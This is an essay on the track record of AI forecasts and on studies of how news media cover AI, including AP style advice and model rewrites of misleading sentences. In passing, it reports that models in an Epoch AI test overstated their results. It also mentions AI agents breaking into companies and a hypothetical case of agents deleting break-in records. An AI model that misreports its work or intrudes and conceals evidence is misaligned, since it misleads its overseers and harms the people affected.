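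OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. Retraction Watch's October 2026 report, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", counts solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI", from the same month, adds that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these research problems, which would surprise anyone who believed the headlines of August 2025, but it made no progress on the rest.

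Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because a program can check a proof. Epoch AI tested work closer to the kind that forecasts of runaway progress depend on. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated what they had done in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

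Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic adds that the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

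The human standard probably accounts for part of the difference. A week's work by two people is a modest target, whereas Epoch AI chose a method that had already beaten the alternatives researchers had tried. Neither test supports the claim that progress has stalled, but Epoch AI's result is evidence against the view that today's models can already replace the people who think of new methods. The AI Futures Project expects models to do that in 2027.

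### Why these cases don't give a hit rate

It is tempting to add up the results and declare a winner.

| Claim | Deadline | By 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A perceptron that reads and writes (1958) | about July 1959 | missed |
| A machine with average human intelligence (1970) | November 1978 | missed |
| AI writes 90% of code (March 2025) | September 2025 | missed |
| AGI, according to Klein's callers (March 2025) | March 2028 | open |
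| Superintelligence in AI 2027 (April 2025) | end of 2027 | open |
| AI has hit a wall (November 2024) | none | true of pretraining for a time, false of AI |
| Progress is slowing (March 2025) | none | false on METR's measure |
| AI may not get much better (August 2025) | none | it got much better |

On this count, the optimists got none of their three predictions right. The sceptics can't be scored because none of them named a date, but that doesn't mean they did better. Their claims also matched events poorly, and were only too vague to be formally counted as wrong. Vagueness protects optimists too, since adding "could" or "may" makes almost any forecast impossible to prove wrong.

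Unequal deadlines also distort the count, though less obviously. Until AGI exists, a forecast that it will arrive by a certain year can be proved wrong when that year passes, but it can't yet be proved right. The hit rate for such forecasts therefore stays at zero until AGI arrives, even if every current forecast is about to come true. Predictions of a stall have a similar problem. They have all failed so far, but that would also be the case if a stall were still to come.

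A track record compiled from memory also depends on which predictions people remember. Suppose forecasters made 200 predictions and got half right, but people remember 30 of the 100 misses, because misses are funny, and only five of the 100 hits. The remembered record would then be five hits in 35, or 14%. Amodei's speech includes a correct forecast that hardly anyone mentions. Minutes before the line about code, he said that Anthropic's models might that year reach the company's third safety level, where a model could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Anthropic applied that level's safeguards in May 2025, though this was an easy forecast to get right because the decision was the company's own.

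Fixing the list of predictions in advance avoids selection bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The margin of error is wide even with 69 predictions. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 48% would run from about 36% to 59%. With five hits out of ten, it would run from 19% to 81%. The hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because easy ones, such as that next year's models will be better, can produce a rate of 100%.

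Asking forecasters for numbers avoids part of this problem, because people can then measure the size and direction of an error. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest analysed a survey in which people had forecast AI's progress during 2025. The forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, expecting about half the actual figure.

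## What studies of AI coverage have found, and the advice given to reporters

People on every side of the dispute remember Klein's interview and Roose's column, but hardly anyone could name an ordinary AI story from the same month. Memory is therefore a poor guide to typical news coverage, as it is to forecasts. Researchers use content analysis instead. They pick a period and some news outlets, collect the articles that fit, and code each one by the same rules.

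### Whom reporters quote

People from industry were prominent in AI news long before ChatGPT. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (Reuters Institute, 2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities, according to Nielsen's 2024 summary of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He also reports similar findings from Canada and cites a review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story.

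Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The Times tended to call company staff "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. The 2018 and 2024 studies covered different countries and counted sources differently, so they don't show that industry's share doubled between those years. Barakat doesn't say how many articles she sampled.

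For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three trained graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that the Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The balance varied greatly with the sources. Sources counted as "invested" if they had a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it.

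| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of an article may explain much of this. A story about a new product naturally quotes its makers, while a story about a program that wrongly rejects job applicants quotes the applicants. Adding an outside expert to the product story wouldn't necessarily change its tone. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves. In the Times, 38% of the articles that cited only invested people still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Journal.

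A high share of industry sources shows whose claims reporters heard, but it doesn't show that the coverage was wrong, because some of those claims were true. Amodei's forecast about code failed, but Anthropic's public report on its own progress turned out to understate it. To measure credulity, a researcher would have to collect claims that reporters repeated, wait a year and check each one, as others eventually checked Uber's figures for drivers' pay.

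### How often they mention AGI, and in what tone

Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, meaning grandiose expectations together with a rise in coverage, and found little. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. The researchers drew examples of both grand expectations and AI's shortcomings from Roose's 2021 Times articles. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present. The term "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it mostly criticised it.

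All of these articles came out before ChatGPT and more than two and a half years before Klein's interview. In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser studied American news up to November 2023 and found that journalists still mostly wrote "AI" rather than "AGI" or "generative AI".

Counting uses of the term "AGI" can, however, miss articles that convey the idea without naming it. The 2018 British study suggested that coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve nearly any problem.

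In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied AI coverage from January 2022 to September 2024 in 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two AI models state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. People who checked a sample of 100 articles found most of the keywords relevant. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a moral of caution. The gap fell to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the more negative tone of North American stories.

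That adjustment may remove too much, because if worry about AI makes a story both negative and cautionary, adjusting for negativity removes part of what the study was meant to measure. Another of the study's comparisons is more informative. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles from the same outlets that appeared in the search but weren't mainly about AI. These outlets were more negative than those in other regions, but not because of AI.

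Coverage of AI in business is more positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that, in a hand-coded sample of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, 47% were positive and 32% neutral. Some executives complain that the press is hostile while some critics complain that it is promotional, which may be because they read different sections of the newspaper.

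João Magalhães and Rik Smit reject both complaints. Their study, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, examined one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this serves the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. His view on who should get more space is a political preference, but the finding describes Klein's interview better than the word "hype" does, because Klein was far from cheerful about AGI but told his audience that it was coming.

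### Two columns among 300,000 articles

None of these studies measures how credulous the AGI columns were, and an average across all AI stories couldn't show it. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. If a thousand of them were credulous columns about AGI, they would make up about a third of one per cent of the total, too few to noticeably change an average.

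The columns could still have mattered a great deal. A content analysis usually gives each article equal weight, so a column that legislators discuss for a week counts the same as a report on a new photo filter. The studies can only show whether the columns resembled the rest of the coverage. The evidence up to 2024 suggests that they were unusual in forecasting AGI but ordinary in relying on insiders.

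### Why newsrooms cover AI this way

Reporters and researchers who explain weak AI coverage mostly blame the news business. In 2023 Paris Martineau, then at The Information, told the Columbia Journalism Review that advertising revenue had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and editors wanted stories that would bring search traffic. "It is systemic," she said. In the same article Subramaniam Vincent, who runs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that companies' statements about what their technology will do tend to lead the coverage.

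The magazine's figures support Vincent. ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release in late November 2022, but online coverage picked up only in January and February. In those months BuzzFeed said it would use the program, Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival. Corporate announcements apparently did more than public use to make chatbots a big story, although editors may also have needed a few weeks to notice how many people were using ChatGPT.

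Launches come so quickly that reporters seldom return to the last one. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that the missing stories are about whether a product worked and whether anyone adopted it. She adds that news organisations value novelty, so a story that takes months to check is hard to get published. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic also blames social media, because a reporter whose feed is full of one subject comes to feel that everyone is discussing it.

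Some of the exaggeration in AI coverage comes from scientists. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, points out that researchers called the game-playing program AlphaZero "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although its builders knew the game's rules and aims. Researchers also treat a high score on a multiple-choice test as evidence of understanding. A reporter with two hours and no training in statistics can hardly be expected to correct researchers' claims about their own work.

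These causes explain rewritten press releases much better than they explain the disputed columns. Klein had time for a long interview with a former White House adviser, and Roose has covered technology for years at one of the world's richest newspapers. Both had the means to ask what would count as AGI. More money for newsrooms would probably improve routine AI coverage, but it would do little to stop well-paid columnists from trusting their sources too much.

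### What coverage does to readers

There is little evidence that AI news changes what readers believe, though people who write about it often assume that it does. In the Vicsek study, researchers coded newspaper articles and did not measure anyone's expectations, but a Corvinus University of Budapest press release, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026), presents the study as showing that media framing strongly influences expectations of AI. The researchers warn in their paper that audiences rarely just adopt the view in the news, and that education, experience and values all affect how people respond.

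*Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of American media, makes a similar leap. It describes coverage that had moved beyond early optimism, and adds that this coverage fuels investment and shapes public perception. Reading articles can establish how coverage changed, but not how it affected investors or the public. Kaiser argues that vague talk of "AI" leaves readers with a picture out of science fiction, and notes that only 18% of Americans had used programs like ChatGPT while more than half were concerned about AI. But people can reasonably worry about things they have never used, such as nuclear weapons.

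The closest evidence that AI coverage affects public opinion is a correlation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that European surveys link differences in media framing to differences in what people think of AI. The influence could run in either direction, because people choose newspapers that share their outlook and editors know what their readers like.

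An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would randomly give some people a column that says AGI is coming and others a version that says it may be, then ask everyone when they expect it. A common rule of thumb for the number of readers needed is

readers in each group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would give a certain answer anyway, and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If half of readers already expect AGI by 2030 and the researchers want to detect a shift of five percentage points, they need about 1,600 people in each group. That is an affordable survey. It would still measure only the effect of a single column, probably on the same day, whereas the usual complaint is about years of coverage.

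### Eighteen pitfalls

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist for reporters. They analysed more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring mistakes into four groups.

| Kind of mistake | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| False comparisons with people | attributing agency to AI; pictures of humanoid robots; comparison with human intelligence; comparison with human skills |
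| Exaggerated, wrong or untestable claims | hyperbole; comparison with electricity or the industrial revolution; unjustified claims about future progress; false claims about progress; misreporting a study; grand terms for ordinary operations |
| Reliance on interested parties | treating company staff as neutral; reusing phrases from publicity material |
| Missing limitations | leaving them out; burying them; presenting them as the view of "skeptics"; hiding human labour; performance figures without uncertainty or caveats; calling AI an inscrutable black box |

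Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in a 1,500-word Times feature from 2019 on Bakpax, an AI product for schools. Almost all of the article's sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan also criticised a CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study it covered found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the story called this the real message.

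Much of the list applies to columns about AGI. Reporters who followed it would have given the margin of error for METR's time horizons instead of printing them to the minute. They would also have distrusted claims about future progress and asked Klein's callers for their reasons.

Other items are out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to comparing AI with human skills because AI tools worked only in a narrow range of settings, which is no longer a fair description of the best models. They also warned against describing AI as acting without human supervision, but many agents now work unsupervised for hours. They objected to the phrase "black box" because it lets developers escape responsibility. One reader asked whether the phrase might still suit large language models. It does, since developers often can't explain a particular answer, but a company is responsible for what its product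 does even when it can't explain the product.

The list's larger gap is that nearly every item is meant to keep reporters from believing too much. An editor could apply all eighteen and still print an unsupported claim that AI has hit a wall. Some of the items apply just as well to skeptical claims, if reporters think to use them that way, because "AI may not get much better than this" is also a claim about future progress and needs evidence.

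In *AI is Changing Science*, Cutts (2026) advises science reporters to learn the strengths and weaknesses of the different technologies that people call AI, and to work out when a scientist's use of one is news. She thinks knowing their own field well helps reporters most. A reporter who has covered astronomy for ten years can tell whether a discovery matters, whatever software the astronomers used.

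### "Think", "feel", "want" and "understand"

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Associated Press (AP) posted advice from its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. It began, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" (Landymore, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, 2026). AP advised reporters to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. It asked them instead to describe what a system does and how well it performs, and to name its makers and the people it might affect (Anika Collier Navaroli, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026).

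The advice was old. AP added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook in August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). In AP's announcement of the guidance, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir had already told reporters to avoid giving AI human characteristics or using gendered pronouns for it. The 2026 post drew more attention because AI agents had been breaking into companies all summer and newspapers had been calling them rogue.

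Three employees of AI companies objected publicly. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball of OpenAI said AI systems clearly think, since they can solve Millennium Prize problems, and that any definition of thinking that excludes them is flawed. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had said the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. He wrote that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally.

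Their employers benefit when the public thinks of AI as a mind, but the objections have some merit. AP put four quite different verbs in one sentence. Nobody knows how to check whether a program feels anything, but "understand" often means only being able to use what one has read to answer new questions, and anyone can test a model for that. Ball's example supports "think" in a similar practical sense, but it is irrelevant to "feel" and "want".

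Shevlin's argument works less well for news about AI than for films. When a driver says the car doesn't want to start, everyone knows cars have no wishes. But readers of a story about AI agents can't be sure whether the reporter is speaking figuratively, because some respectable people think the literal claim may be true. AP could have made this point without announcing what AI systems can't do.

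It is hard to describe AI agents without human verbs, because ordinary English has few others for what agents do. AP's own Stylebook uses one in the edition released in May 2026, where the entry on "AI agent" describes systems designed to "act autonomously" (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest describing what people build or use a system to do, though they concede that the substitutes can be longer and a little clunky.

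Sometimes the substitute also loses information. Suppose agents break into a company and then delete some files. Writing that they "tried to cover up the hack" assumes a motive, but writing only that they "deleted files" leaves out why the deletion matters. The best solution is to report the evidence, for example that the agents deleted only the records of the break-in, or that one agent had sent another a message proposing this, so that readers can judge whether "cover up" is fair.

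*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 English-language articles from 2022 to 2024, found that descriptions of AI in terms of human thought were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions. Editors can therefore probably change how their newspapers write about AI. Whether that would change what readers believe is a separate question. Davis (2026) argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI, a claim that an experiment could also test.

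### Rewriting two sentences

All this advice is easier to judge on a particular sentence. Here is an invented one of the kind critics complain about:

> Artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2028, according to two people at a leading AI lab, and a chart of AI's exponential progress shows why.

A reporter would have to go back to both sources before rewriting it and ask what they mean by AGI, how likely they think it is, what they have seen and what they own. In the version below, the company Norvane, its staff and their answers are invented, but the chart is METR's and the figures from it are real.

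> Two researchers at the AI company Norvane say it may build software by the end of 2028 that can do almost any computer-based job as well as an experienced employee. One puts the chance at 60%, the other at 40%. Both own shares in Norvane, which is raising money, and both rely partly on the same unpublished test results. They also point to a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI. It shows rapid growth in the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates are rough. For one model this year, METR estimated 12 hours, with a range from five to 66. The chart doesn't show how well AI does other kinds of work. Both agree that they will have been wrong if, on 31 December 2028, the best system still fails more than a tenth of a published list of 500 tasks from office jobs.

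One of the two sources thinks AGI probably won't arrive by 2028, which readers couldn't tell from the original sentence. "By 2028" could also have meant the start or the end of the year. The researchers had seen the same test results, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

The rewrite is several times as long as the original, and many editors wouldn't print all of it. A shorter version could keep the most important parts: "Two Norvane researchers, both shareholders, put the chance of software that can do almost any computer-based job by the end of 2028 at 60% and 40%. The public evidence they cite covers only software tasks." If the sources refuse to give odds or to say what would prove them wrong, the reporter can report the refusal or leave out the date.

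The same treatment works on a sceptical sentence, also invented:

> AI has stalled: Norvane's new model is barely better than the last one, and experts say the technology has hit a wall.

Suppose "barely better" refers to a test of each new model on 200 fresh programming problems, and "experts" means one professor and one investor.

> Norvane's new model solved 71% of the problems in a programming test, up from 69% for its predecessor. The previous upgrade had added 15 points. That looks like a slowdown, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance because each model faced only 200 problems. The test doesn't measure other abilities. A computer scientist who thinks AI has stalled says she will change her mind if any company's model scores 85% on this test by the end of 2027. She has a book on the AI bubble coming out in May, and an investor who agrees with her has bet against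 Norvane's shares.

The claim about chance is the one a reporter is most likely to get wrong. A slowdown is a difference between two gains, so it depends on three scores, each with its own error. The gains here were 15 points and 2 points, which differ by 13. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √((0.54 × 0.46 + 4 × 0.69 × 0.31 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 200) ≈ 0.16

or about 16 points. The middle score has the largest effect because it enters both gains. If the middle model was lucky, the earlier gain looks too big and the later one too small. With 2,000 problems for each model, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, and the same three scores would be good evidence that progress on this test had slowed. The reporter could then write exactly that, about programming and about Norvane, but would still need results from other companies and other kinds of work before writing that AI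 had stalled.
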